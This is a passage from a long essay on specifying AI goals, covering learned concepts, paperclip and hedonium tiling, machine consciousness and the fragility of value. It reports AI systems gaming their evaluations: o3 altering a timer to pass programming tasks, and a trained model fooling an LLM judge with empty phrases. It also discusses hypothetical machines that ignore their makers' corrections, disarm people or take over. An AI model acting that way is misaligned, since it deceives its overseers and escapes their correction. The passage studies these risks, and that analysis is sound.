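By 2008, Hibbard had dropped smiles and proposed that any mind much more intelligent than a normal human must value the "long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". This rules out smiley faces, but the machine still has to learn what counts as a mind and as satisfaction with life. A very simple mind that is content with everything might qualify, and would take far fewer resources to satisfy than a human.

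The counting argument shows that examples are not enough, but it doesn't show that machines will generalise badly. There are just as many possible concepts of a cat, and neural networks still learned to recognise cats in new photographs. Yudkowsky seems to have underrated how well networks can generalise. In the same essay he ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Eight years later, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo included a network that had learned from expert games and then from playing against itself. Without looking ahead, this network won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. The full program also used search, and Yudkowsky was writing about chess, but learning from examples achieved much more than he expected.

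His argument is stronger for objects very unlike the training examples, because success on ordinary cases is weak evidence of success on them. A powerful machine can also create such objects itself instead of waiting to come across them.

### Knowing what people meant

Many people feel that a superintelligence could not make such a stupid mistake. One reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* wrote that a superhuman AI would presumably know what people want better than they do. Richard Loosemore developed this objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argued that people would see it as a sign of insanity if someone proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. He saw no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when it came from a machine.

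Loosemore argued against the idea of a machine that follows its plan despite overwhelming evidence that the plan defeats the purpose of its goal. He thought a machine that reasoned this way would do so throughout its development, and would never learn enough about the world to outwit anyone. Another critic gave the example of a machine that is asked for a sweater and knits the smallest one it can to save yarn, and said its owners would scrap it long before it became dangerous.

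Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did. But a machine acts on its goal as well as its beliefs, and its makers have to set that goal while the machine is still too limited to understand them. By the time it realises that they made a mistake, it has no reason to correct it unless its goal already gives it one. Protests would change its beliefs about what people want but not its goal, so it would carry on making Super Happy Agents.

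The makers could give the superintelligence the goal of doing what they mean. Bensinger thought this might work, but they would still have to build that goal into a machine that didn't yet understand the words, and they couldn't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its starting code. He also doubted that working out what people mean in general would be any easier than working out what they value.

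His reply shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal, but not that engineers will build machines with one fixed goal that overrides everything else. Loosemore thought competent engineers wouldn't. He preferred a design in which a very large number of constraints, drawn from everything the machine knows, would influence each decision. Loosemore's claim that a dangerous machine would have failed early seems weaker, because a machine whose owners reject tiny sweaters has a good reason to knit full-sized ones for as long as it depends on their approval.

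Language models sometimes act against a user's intentions even when they can identify those intentions correctly. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on programming tasks, in one case by altering the timer that measured how fast its code ran. When METR asked the model whether its conduct matched what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. The harm was trivial, and the model had no fixed goal of the kind Bensinger describes.

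### The language-model objection

Matthew Barnett made the point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that designers no longer have to convey human concepts to a machine that understands nothing. He argued that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. GPT-4, then the most capable language model, could already do this about as well as an ordinary person for most situations described to it. If asked whether a planet of tiny programs containing large numbers would be a good replacement for humanity, it would almost certainly answer no. Designers could therefore take a machine's goal from such a model before anyone had built a superintelligence.

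Barnett's claim was about the function that designers could give to a machine as its goal. This is easy to confuse with the fact that any intelligent machine will learn about human values as it learns about the world. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

Yudkowsky replied that putting something into a machine's preferences is different from putting it into its predictive model, and that MIRI had always worried about preferences. He thinks progress on prediction helps only a little, because prediction was never the main difficulty. His earlier writing only partly supports this. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communication, specifically "transmitting category boundaries", and says that training data cannot fully convey them. If a language model has learned most of those boundaries from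 human writing, that particular problem looks easier than it did in 2008.

How much easier this is depends on what the model has learned. In comments on the essay in 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that an unfriendly machine would form very accurate categories for what people approve of, but that these would include bribes and successful lies. A machine can predict how people will react without working out what they would think if they knew all the facts and had a thousand years to reflect. Today's models were not built to manipulate anyone, and they can discuss the difference between approval and informed approval quite sensibly. But they learned that difference from people who have never had to judge most of the things a superintelligence could make.

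A function that works when someone asks it a question may also fail when a machine searches for whatever it rates highly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case in which researchers trained a language model to answer questions, while another language model compared its answers with the correct ones and gave the reward. The trained model stopped answering and produced little more than opening phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge often marked as correct. Even a single colon sometimes passed, including with some of the strongest commercial models as judges, although all these judges could tell a colon from a right answer if someone asked them directly.

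The researchers then trained a new judge on 20,000 examples of empty answers, and it rejected nearly all of them. This is encouraging for designers who can see the failure and correct it, but other meaningless answers might still pass. Correcting a judge would also be much harder if a superintelligence were already acting on its verdicts.

### Realistic faces and meaningless images

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that learned concepts are so brittle. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares human values with human faces. A face is complicated, and a small mistake can make one horrifying. Yet image generators learned from examples to produce faces that most people cannot tell from photographs, and nobody had to write down what a face is. Someone might have predicted that they would leave out noses or get some other detail badly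 wrong. Grace sees no obvious reason why values should be harder to learn well enough.

Her comparison is good evidence that machines can learn a complicated concept from examples. But an image generator draws typical faces, while a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tested something closer to maximising in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They began with random images, kept those that a trained classifier rated highest for some category, altered them slightly, and repeated this many times. A classifier of handwritten digits soon labelled images that looked like static as digits with more than 99.99% confidence. Another version of the method produced abstract patterns that a classifier of everyday objects labelled with a median confidence of about 88%. Some had features of the object, such as the stitching of a baseball,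 but most were unrecognisable. The classifiers were still good at recognising ordinary photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the meaningless images to the training data under a separate label. When they repeated the search, the everyday-object classifier's median confidence fell from 88% to about 12%. The digit classifier remained just as easy to fool after many rounds of retraining. Retraining can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, and the researchers could only find out which by searching again.

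Later work has produced more recognisable images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier to give the same answer when an adversary changes an image slightly. Changing an image to raise this classifier's score produced recognisable animals and objects. The search started from a blurry average of the category and could move only a limited distance, so it did not cover all possible images. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker searched at many resolutions at once and got natural-looking pictures from an ordinary model that matches images with text. The model had apparently learned what things look like, and earlier searches had exploited its weaknesses with fine patterns that meant nothing to people.

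Many image generators also produce worse pictures when users set "guidance" too high. This setting makes the picture match the request more closely. Google researchers reported in 2022 that high guidance in their generator, Imagen, improved the match but eventually produced oversaturated, unnatural images.

These results support Grace's view of learning and Yudkowsky's view of unrestrained search. Better training has made the highest-scoring images look much more like the real thing, which is a good reason not to treat molecular smiley faces as inevitable. But the researchers judged the images by looking at them, which would not be enough to judge a replacement for a person.

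### Replacements that behave like people

A machine with a very good concept of a person might never accept the Super Happy Agent as a person, but it might still accept something that talks, works, laughs and comforts its friends as a person does without feeling anything. If its goal counts people by how they behave, the machine has no reason to spend resources on anything that doesn't affect behaviour, and consciousness may be one of those things.

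Bostrom described a world like this in *Superintelligence*. His "Disneyland without children" is a society with great wealth, extraordinary technology, and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. In his account, digital minds competing for work could produce this world without any single machine defining happiness wrongly. Minds that spend less on leisure and enjoyment can make more copies of themselves. Later, they might find it cheaper to hand over more and more of their mental tasks to standard software modules. Each replacement raises productivity, and eventually only modules trading with one another are left. He did not predict this outcome, since it depends on conscious minds costing more to run than some other way of doing the same work.

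Something that can plan and hold a conversation like a person may not be conscious. A comment written on MIRI's behalf, in the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, suggests that human consciousness is a physical process that evolved because it was useful, and that something similar might well be useful to an AI. But it also says that consciousness and intelligence are separate issues. Engineers don't have to work with neurons or with bodies that need food and rest, as evolution did. They built aircraft without feathers, so they may also find ways to build machines with these abilities but without whatever makes people conscious.

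The loss would be hard to detect because the usual evidence of consciousness is behaviour. People assume others are conscious partly because others act and speak like them. A replacement that has learned to act like a person would produce the same evidence whether or not it felt anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called this the gaming problem in *What Has Feelings?* (2023). A language model that has read billions of human sentences about pain can describe pain convincingly, so its descriptions are very weak evidence that it feels any.

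Inspecting a system's machinery would help us tell whether it is conscious only if we had a theory of what to look for. Suppose someone runs an exact simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer. Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, would say the simulation is conscious. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, it would have little or no consciousness, however well it behaved. Observing the simulation couldn't settle the disagreement, because both views predict the same observations. If people replaced themselves with such simulations, a functionalist might think that little of value had been lost, while a supporter of integrated information theory would think that nearly everyone was gone.

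Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues made a serious attempt at a practical test for consciousness in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They drew 14 indicators from several scientific theories, such as whether a system has a limited workspace that broadcasts information to all its parts. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. They assumed functionalism as a working hypothesis, so their list won't persuade anyone who rejects it. A machine optimising for the indicators could also produce a system that meets all 14 using as few resources as possible.

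David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that some replacements would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the person's consciousness faded along the way, they would still insist that colours were vivid when they had become dim, despite being rational about everything else. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the final system would be as conscious as the original. Even if he is right, his argument covers only replacements that keep the brain's detailed organisation, and a machine trying to use fewer resources would drop as much of that organisation as it could.

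In its comment, MIRI hopes that solving alignment would solve this problem too. People care about the happiness and suffering of all minds, so a machine that shared their values would too, and it could work out which systems were conscious. That is plausible for a machine that treats consciousness as an open question and is cautious until it knows the answer. But a machine that learned its concept of consciousness from examples of people talking about their feelings might confidently classify things as conscious when they talk about feelings but have none. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat simulated people who suffer as mere calculations.

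### Whether machines could be worthy heirs

Some people deny that replacement by machines would necessarily be a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and he looked forward to them going further than people could. Parents do not usually think the world has gone wrong because their children will outlive them and hold different opinions. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton said in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for succession by machines and not resist it.

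One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gave a harsher reason. He thought that keeping unmodified humans would hold civilisation back, and that aliens with fewer scruples might eventually wipe it out. Another reader argued that if people became pure survival machines to avoid being replaced by one, giving up everything else they cared about, they would bring about much the same result themselves. This reader thought it better to spend enough on defence and accept some risk. Yudkowsky added that anyone who calls a machine better than humanity is still using a human standard, and that a machine will not meet that standard unless someone builds it to.

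Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took a more cautious position in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018). He thinks an AI that doesn't do what humans want could still be a good successor, meaning one that people would have reason to be glad to hand the world over to. He doesn't think being conscious or intelligent would be enough, and he warns against relying on sympathy, since a machine can be very good at evoking it.

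Moravec's descendants and the Super Happy Agent would both replace people, but they have little else in common. A successor that is conscious, curious and fond of its friends would preserve much of what people value, and someone who cares about those things has little reason to object merely because it runs on silicon. People who value their own lives, or the survival of humanity in particular, would still have lost something. It would also matter whether people chose over several generations to have digital children or a machine killed everyone to free up the electricity. In either case, someone would have to know whether the successors were conscious before it was too late to change course.

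## Filling the universe with copies of one thing

Once a machine has found the object that counts towards its goal and takes the fewest resources to make, it may have no reason to make anything else. Tiling means filling all available space and matter with copies of the pattern that scores best. Yudkowsky's galaxy of molecular smiley faces is an example. The best-known case is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would use up the Earth, including the people on it, and then spread beyond it. The NZ Herald quotes Bostrom telling an audience in Santa Fe that "you get this bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe".

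### When copying one design is the best plan

Whether a machine fills the universe with copies of one thing depends on how its goal combines the values of many objects. Suppose it has materials for a million objects and far more than a million designs to choose from. A single object of the best design is worth 10 points, and a single object of any other design is worth 9. The table compares three things it could make, under three goals.

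| Goal | A million copies of the best design | A thousand copies each of a thousand designs | A million different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for every object | 10,000,000 | 9,001,000 | 9,000,001 |
| Diminishing returns (n copies of a design are worth √n times as much as one) | 10,000 | about 285,000 | 9,000,001 |
| Points for every object, plus 5 for each new design | 10,000,005 | 9,006,000 | 14,000,001 |

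Only the machine that simply adds up the points for every object does best by making copies of one design. It would make nothing but the best design even if that design were only slightly better than the others, worth 9.001 points instead of 10.

A bonus for new designs gives less protection if the designs can run out. With only a thousand designs, the machine with diminishing returns would still make roughly a thousand copies of each. The machine with the bonus would make one object of each design and then use the remaining 99.9% of its materials for more copies of the best one. If the bonus were less than one point, this machine would make only the best design, because every other design scores a point less.

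A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 12* wanted people to stop talking about paperclip maximisers, arguing that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and would settle for results that were good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon said people do. But a machine with many goals can still fill the universe with copies of one thing if the value of one goal keeps growing in proportion to resources. For example, a machine might value books and paperclips, which take the same materials, and score outcomes as 1,000 × ln(books) + paperclips. The thousandth book adds about one point, the same as a paperclip, so the machine stops making books there. With materials for a million objects it makes 999,000 paperclips, and with materials for a trillion it still makes only a thousand books.

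### Why a modest goal may still lead to expansion

A machine whose goal was to make a fixed number of paperclips could still fill space with computers, sensors and defences, because it could not rule out that it had miscounted the paperclips or had false memories of making them. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. It would be no better than paperclips for anyone who needed the space.

Suppose the machine scores 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After its first count, it assigns a 1% chance to a mistake. Each further check cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was, because the machine corrects any error it finds. The first of these checks adds 0.009 to its expected score and the next adds 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, and stopping adds nothing to the score, so the machine has a reason to keep checking, however many resources that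 takes. If the paperclips also have to go on existing, it has a reason to guard them against thieves, asteroids and anyone who might want the steel.

A small penalty for effort would change this. If each check lowered the machine's score by a millionth of a point, it would stop after four. However, the penalty would have to reflect how a check affects everyone else. Otherwise, the machine might lose few points for dismantling a city for parts.

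A deadline may work better. If a machine has to deliver a carton of milk within ten minutes, nothing it does in the eleventh minute can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to go on checking. A machine told to deliver the milk as soon as possible might keep checking, because if its first delivery had somehow failed, a late one would still be worth something. But even with a deadline, a very powerful machine could do a lot of damage in ten minutes, and it might not be certain that its clock was right.

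A quota of ten million paperclips a year might also restrain a machine. If it seized the Earth to recount this year's paperclips, people could respond by disrupting next year's production, and that risk is probably greater than the risk of a miscount after thousands of counts. But this argument works only while people can fight back, and the risk of disruption gives the machine a reason to disarm them.

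The reading group suggested limits on computing time, energy and territory, and letting the machine stop once it was, say, 95% certain. One participant proposed telling it to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The participant thought that anyone who can specify ten paperclips can also specify the rest. That seems doubtful, because "the world going on as usual" is much harder to define than a paperclip.

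To expand across a galaxy, a machine would have to build other machines and rely on them to keep its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which uses "tiling" in a different sense. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the agents themselves form the repeating pattern. An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving such successors because of Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of logic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent therefore cannot fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead of demanding proofs. An agent with any goal could tile in this sense, even one that valued endless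 variety.

### Boredom and the search for something better

People seldom want a million copies of anything, partly because repetition bores them. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that a machine would not get bored unless its designers gave it something like boredom. Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the most important human qualities.

He thought people should seek novelty in most of the things they do, between two extremes. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind in response to evidence. In his view, an activity is novel when it teaches something that earlier insights did not cover, so playing one level of a video game for ever is boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

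Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it knows. Consider a machine with T turns. On each turn, it can try a new design, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or reuse the best design so far. If it tries m designs and then repeats the best of them, its expected total is

m/2 + (T − m) × m/(m + 1).

This is highest when m is close to √(2T), so a machine with a longer future spends a larger share of it repeating itself. With 100 turns, the machine should spend about 13 exploring, or 13%. With 10,000 turns it should spend about 140, or 1.4%, and with a million turns about 1,400, or 0.14%.

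Yudkowsky expects that a paperclip maximiser would, roughly speaking, put a lot of effort into research at first, then less as the improvements became smaller, and would use the most efficient known method over and over. He also imagines aliens who do not value novelty for its own sake. They might all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found, while machines without consciousness looked for a better one.

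Critics reply that a capable machine would develop something like boredom by itself, because curiosity is useful to almost any agent and one that keeps doing what no longer works will fail at most tasks. Danckert (2023) gives this view some support by explaining human boredom through its role in keeping people mentally engaged. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution may have given people boredom because exploring was useful, but he argues that people now value novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A machine that explores only when exploring is useful will stop once it no longer is. For example, a gold-mining machine might soon abandon unprofitable research but never get bored of digging.

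Other critics say the search would never end, because a complex world always contains more to discover. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of problems have no general method for solving them, and a machine filling the universe with paperclips might keep meeting new cases. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich.

The model with T turns partly supports these critics. A machine with a longer future explores more in total, but for a smaller share of its time. The share falls towards zero because no design can be worth more than 1. If research could raise output without limit, the share could stay the same. For instance, if every doubling of research raised output by about 7%, the machine would do best to spend about 9% of its resources on research, however much it had.

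Paperclip production probably has a limit, since each paperclip needs some minimum amount of material. Video games show what can happen near such a limit. *Elden Ring* offers most players many hours of varied challenges, but by 2022 expert players had found glitches that let them finish it in under seven minutes. Someone who cares only about speed has little reason to play the rest. A goal such as proving theorems might have no comparable limit, and a machine pursuing it might keep discovering things for as long as it existed, though people might not be there to enjoy them.

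Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that people value novelty as much as he says. One pointed to people who are happy to win the same way year after year and who want a new car mainly as a sign of status. Another mentioned people who have played the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that a fair number of people, including friends of his, accept a future that repeats the best experience for ever. Yudkowsky may therefore be describing a value that only some people hold.

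A future without repetition can also fail to be worth having. Carlsmith gives the example of the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating cycle. A machine rewarded for each new design could collect the reward by printing one block of digits after another. *God mode is boring* contrasts a nursery rhyme, which a listener can predict after a few bars, with the noise of a dial-up modem, which varies much more and is just as dull. Designers who wanted a machine to preserve variety would have to specify which differences matter, and a mistake could lead it to produce endless static.

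### The case for hedonium

Almost nobody thinks a second trillion paperclips would improve the universe. A universe full of hedonium is harder to dismiss, because hedonium would feel pleasure. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, the philosopher David Pearce claims that nothing would matter in itself if no being could feel pleasure or pain. He mentions a "utilitronium shockwave", in which matter optimised for well-being spreads through space, and asks, without answering, whether a benevolent utilitarian superintelligence might convert people into such matter. A hedonist who answers yes can argue as follows.

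1. Only the way experiences feel matters for its own sake.
2. A pleasure matters equally whoever feels it, and it does not matter less because someone else has felt one exactly like it.
3. A larger total of pleasure, minus pain, is better.
4. Matter arranged only to produce pleasure would yield far more of it than the same matter used to support human lives.

If all four premises are true, the best future consists almost entirely of hedonium.

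The second premise makes copying acceptable. If two people in different cities enjoy exactly the same taste of strawberries, it would be odd to say that only one of them counts. Pain is a more persuasive example, because few people would think a second person's torture mattered less if it exactly matched the first person's. Someone who discounts copies of pleasure but not copies of pain has to explain the difference.

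A hedonist sees boredom as just another unpleasant feeling, and hedonium would not include it, so boredom alone doesn't count against hedonium. One utilitarian reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason for people not to collapse into "orgasmium", which is much the same thing, once they had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

It may still seem terrible that the people alive now would disappear. Pearce asks whether future minds will share our ordinary idea of personal identity, and refers to Parfit, who argued that a person's identity consists only of connections between their mental states. If no lasting self exists, replacing people with hedonium may not destroy what they think it does. Pearce also points out that educating babies replaces them with adults, and nobody calls this killing babies. A hedonist could describe converting people into blissful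 matter as a further stage of growing up.

The fourth premise is partly a guess. Human bodies spend much of their energy on things that are not especially pleasant, and pleasure usually fades once it has served its function, so an arrangement built for pleasure could probably produce much more of it with the same energy. But nobody knows what physical arrangements produce pleasure, or whether a very simple one could feel any. If it could not, the hedonist would be in the same position as the machine that makes Super Happy Agents.

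### Objections to hedonium

The comparison with babies seems weak. A child remembers some of what happened to it, keeps many of its attachments, and becomes an adult who can do nearly everything the child could and much more. Hedonium would presumably have no memories, plans or friends. Parfit's view does not remove this objection, because he thought the connections between a person's mental states were what mattered in survival, and conversion would destroy them. The hedonist can reply that those connections are valuable only because of how they make people feel. But this repeats the first premise, and someone who loves a particular person may be more confident in that love than in the premise.

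Those who value variety can hold that copies of a pleasure have some value, but less than the original. They can treat pain differently, holding that every torture is equally bad for its victim, but that a good future needs more than a large amount of what is good for the beings in it. A universe that endlessly repeated one perfect song would lack all the other songs. *Against Against Boredom* adds that people who became content with boredom would end any possibility of further growth, and that they should not remove the feeling until they are sure why they have it. It also objects that removing boredom would improve people's feelings instead of their well-being. Hedonists deny that these are different, so this last objection will persuade only those who already reject hedonism.

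Hedonium also achieves nothing. It could include the feeling of having cured a disease or raised a child, but no disease would be cured and no child would exist. The experience machine thought experiment relies on a similar worry, and surveys about it give hedonists some reason to doubt how widely people share that worry. Still, people often give up pleasure to finish something difficult, and many would not accept a false memory of finishing it as a substitute.

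Hedonists and their opponents can agree about nearly all ordinary decisions and still disagree completely about whether to fill the universe with copies of one thing. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who makes this point about moral theories in general. Most theories approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, but utilitarianism taken to extremes might recommend tiling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality taken to extremes might have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

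If hedonism is true, protecting human variety could waste nearly all of the future's potential value, unless people could divide the universe's resources between hedonium and human lives. If it is false, a machine that converted everything to hedonium might destroy nearly everything of value while its makers believed it had succeeded. Even if everyone became a hedonist, the designers would have to describe pleasure correctly. Carlsmith asks what would stop utilitarians from splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Each group might then see the others' hedonium as little better than paperclips.

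Someone who is unsure whether hedonism is true cannot easily decide whether to make hedonium by calculating expected value. Suppose hedonium would contain a million times as much pleasure as a human civilisation using the same resources. Even a 1% chance that hedonism is true would then seem to make hedonium ten thousand times as valuable, in expectation, as the civilisation. But this assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in hedonism as in rival theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare them. The same reasoning would also favour any other theory under which the stakes were large enough.

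Waiting is a better response to the uncertainty, and a hedonist should lose very little by it. If the future lasts a billion years, spending the first thousand thinking about hedonium would give up about a millionth of its possible pleasure. If people converted everything to hedonium at once and were wrong, nobody would be left to undo it.

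## How much is lost when one part of value is left out

Hedonium would preserve one thing that people value and lose the rest. The designers of a superintelligence might instead describe nearly everything people value and miss a single item. The fragility of value is the claim that strong optimisation for even these slightly wrong values would produce a future with little or no value.

Yudkowsky made the claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), where he wrote that the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals came, reliably and in detail, from human morality. He imagined minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

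- Without boredom, a mind replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time.
- Without any concern for contact with reality, a mind feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends, but does neither.
- Without any concern for conscious experience, a mind makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

He did not think every omission would do so much damage, and wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value". He also admitted he didn't know whether a mind without consciousness could do such things.

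Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine, so his insistence that the future follow human morality is less parochial than it may sound. He doesn't expect a machine to create such a future unless it shares the human wish for it.

The essay mostly states a conclusion, and Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts on the blog. Its examples also won't persuade everyone, since some people accept endless repetition and many survey respondents would stay in an experience machine.

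Katja Grace raised a different problem, which Carlsmith repeats. Each example removes a whole kind of value and keeps everything else, which is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. Designers might instead include everything and get some of the weights a little wrong. In the town with 10 units to divide between food and medicine, suppose true value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. A machine that uses this formula but gives food 10% too much weight makes about 5.5 units of food and 4.5 of medicine, and loses only about 0.1% of the possible value. A machine that makes the same 10% error but just adds up the units makes no medicine. So how much value a small error loses depends a great deal on how the machine combines the things it values.

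### What the claim assumes

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, restates the claim for any two agents: if their values differ slightly, a future that one optimises very intensely will probably be worth little to the other. He separates this from several other claims that people tend to confuse with it.

The usual argument for the claim is extremal Goodhart, with the machine's values as the proxy. If human values and the machine's values stop agreeing entirely among unfamiliar options, the future that scores highest by the machine's values is, by human values, no better on average than one picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people. However, the argument doesn't establish when or why the agreement breaks down. If it only weakens, the highest-scoring future could still be very good.

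Carlsmith gives some exceptions. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible fully satisfies someone who wants at least one paperclip. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may be about equally content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. A machine might also be "nice", meaning that it gives some weight to other agents' values, and even a small weight could benefit those agents a lot if the machine's other goals took few resources.

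He also thinks that paperclips make the claim look more obvious than it is, because they are very different from human values, not just slightly different. Even a paperclip maximiser that optimises only weakly makes almost nothing that people want. In ordinary work, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of each would probably behave much like an AI with the right ideas. Nobody has worked out, for realistic cases, how hard it would have to optimise before the two behaved very differently.

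Reflection might also lead people who disagree now to the same values, if they had all the facts and plenty of time to think. This could happen even if value is fragile, because agents that ended up with the same values would have no difference for optimisation to magnify. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also tries to imagine the futures that various other people would consider best, and wouldn't be surprised to find them pretty great. He calls these imaginings hazy and doesn't offer them as proof.

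In his earlier essay, Carlsmith considered what would follow if even tiny differences in values ruined everything. Most people would be paperclip maximisers relative to one another, and someone who changed slightly after reading a book could no longer trust their earlier self with the future. Few people believe this, which suggests that small differences between people's values do less harm than the general argument implies. Whether the same is true of machines depends on the goals they start with. Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals, so a machine that starts with different goals could reflect for a million years and still end up with values entirely different from ours.

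The claim also matters less if real agents don't optimise that hard. The standard picture assumes a machine that maximises a utility function, cares only about outcomes, however far in the future, and values each extra galaxy as much as the last. A real machine might also follow rules, or get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the resources. Carlsmith treats each of these as an open question. But a single goal with no limit could still take up most of the resources, as paperclips did for the machine that also valued books.

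Carlsmith partly shares the common intuition that dividing power among many machines with different goals would reduce the danger, but he has not found a good argument for it. If the machines split up the universe and each optimised its own share, the result might be one region of paperclips, one of staples and one of drawing pins, which is no better for people than paperclips everywhere. Competition might stop each machine from pursuing its goal to the extreme, but he couldn't think of a convincing example. In a later talk, he worried that competition might make things worse, because good values could lose to the "locust-like" pursuit of growth and power for their own sake.

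A reader of the earlier essay made a more hopeful comparison, between machines with different values and new people. Every new person has somewhat different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet most people are probably better off in a world of 8 billion than they would be in one of 800 million. If machines were objectionable merely for having different values, ordinary population growth would be objectionable too. The reader added that the comparison might fail if the machines were warlike or formed an alliance against people. It also doesn't cover a single machine that controls everything, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

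Fragility could also affect whether a machine tries to take over. If value is fragile for the machine as well as for people, a future that people optimise is worth almost nothing to the machine, so it has a lot to gain from taking over. People could reduce that incentive by credibly promising the machine some of what it wants. When taking over is very easy, fragility hardly matters, because a machine that would get 99% of what it wants under human control might still take over for the last 1%.

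### Value as a product of several factors

Suppose a future has five features that matter, such as happiness, freedom and variety, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. One low score does limited harm if the future's value is the average of the scores, but can bring it close to zero if the value is their product. For example, a future that scores 0.9 on four features and 0.05 on the fifth has an average of 0.73 but a product of only about 0.03.

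In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) multiply a future's scores on several features to explain how a single flaw could remove most of its value. They treat the scores as independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five features, the average future is worth about 0.03. A quarter of futures are worth more than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best that people can realistically hope for, only about 1.5% of futures are at least half that good.

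Most of this pessimism comes from multiplying the scores. If value were the average of the same five scores, about 70% of futures would be at least half as good as the top one in a thousand. Independence also matters, because a society wise enough to get one thing right may be more likely to get the others right. With multiplication, the share of futures meeting that standard is about 1.5% if the scores are independent, but about 13% if all five are always equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill present this as a toy model, and the main question is whether value behaves more like a product or an average.

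They give two reasons to think it behaves more like a product. First, a single serious problem, such as chronic pain or severe depression, can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. Second, many societies had some terrible flaw, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, that most of their members did not see as one. People also disagree about today's flaws. Someone who thinks animals matter may see a catastrophe in the tens of billions living in misery on farms, while a religious conservative may see one in the loss of faith.

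A very good future could have such a flaw too. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live almost as they like, on an Earth that is once again a natural paradise. This society might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as mere software. It might have chosen the wrong theory of well-being, or have far fewer people than would be best. People there might never notice these flaws, which need not make anyone with a say less content.

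### Fussy and easygoing views

How much value is lost to such a flaw depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best one, and fussy if only a narrow range do. They test this by asking whether people would be likely to reach at least half the value of the best realistic future if they tried no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. On a fussy view, the chance of reaching that level might be below 1%.

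| How the view counts value | Fussy or easygoing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Fussy | A good future has to use nearly everything within reach, and use it in almost the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Fussy | Humanity can probably change the total only slightly, and over so small a range value still grows almost in proportion to resources |
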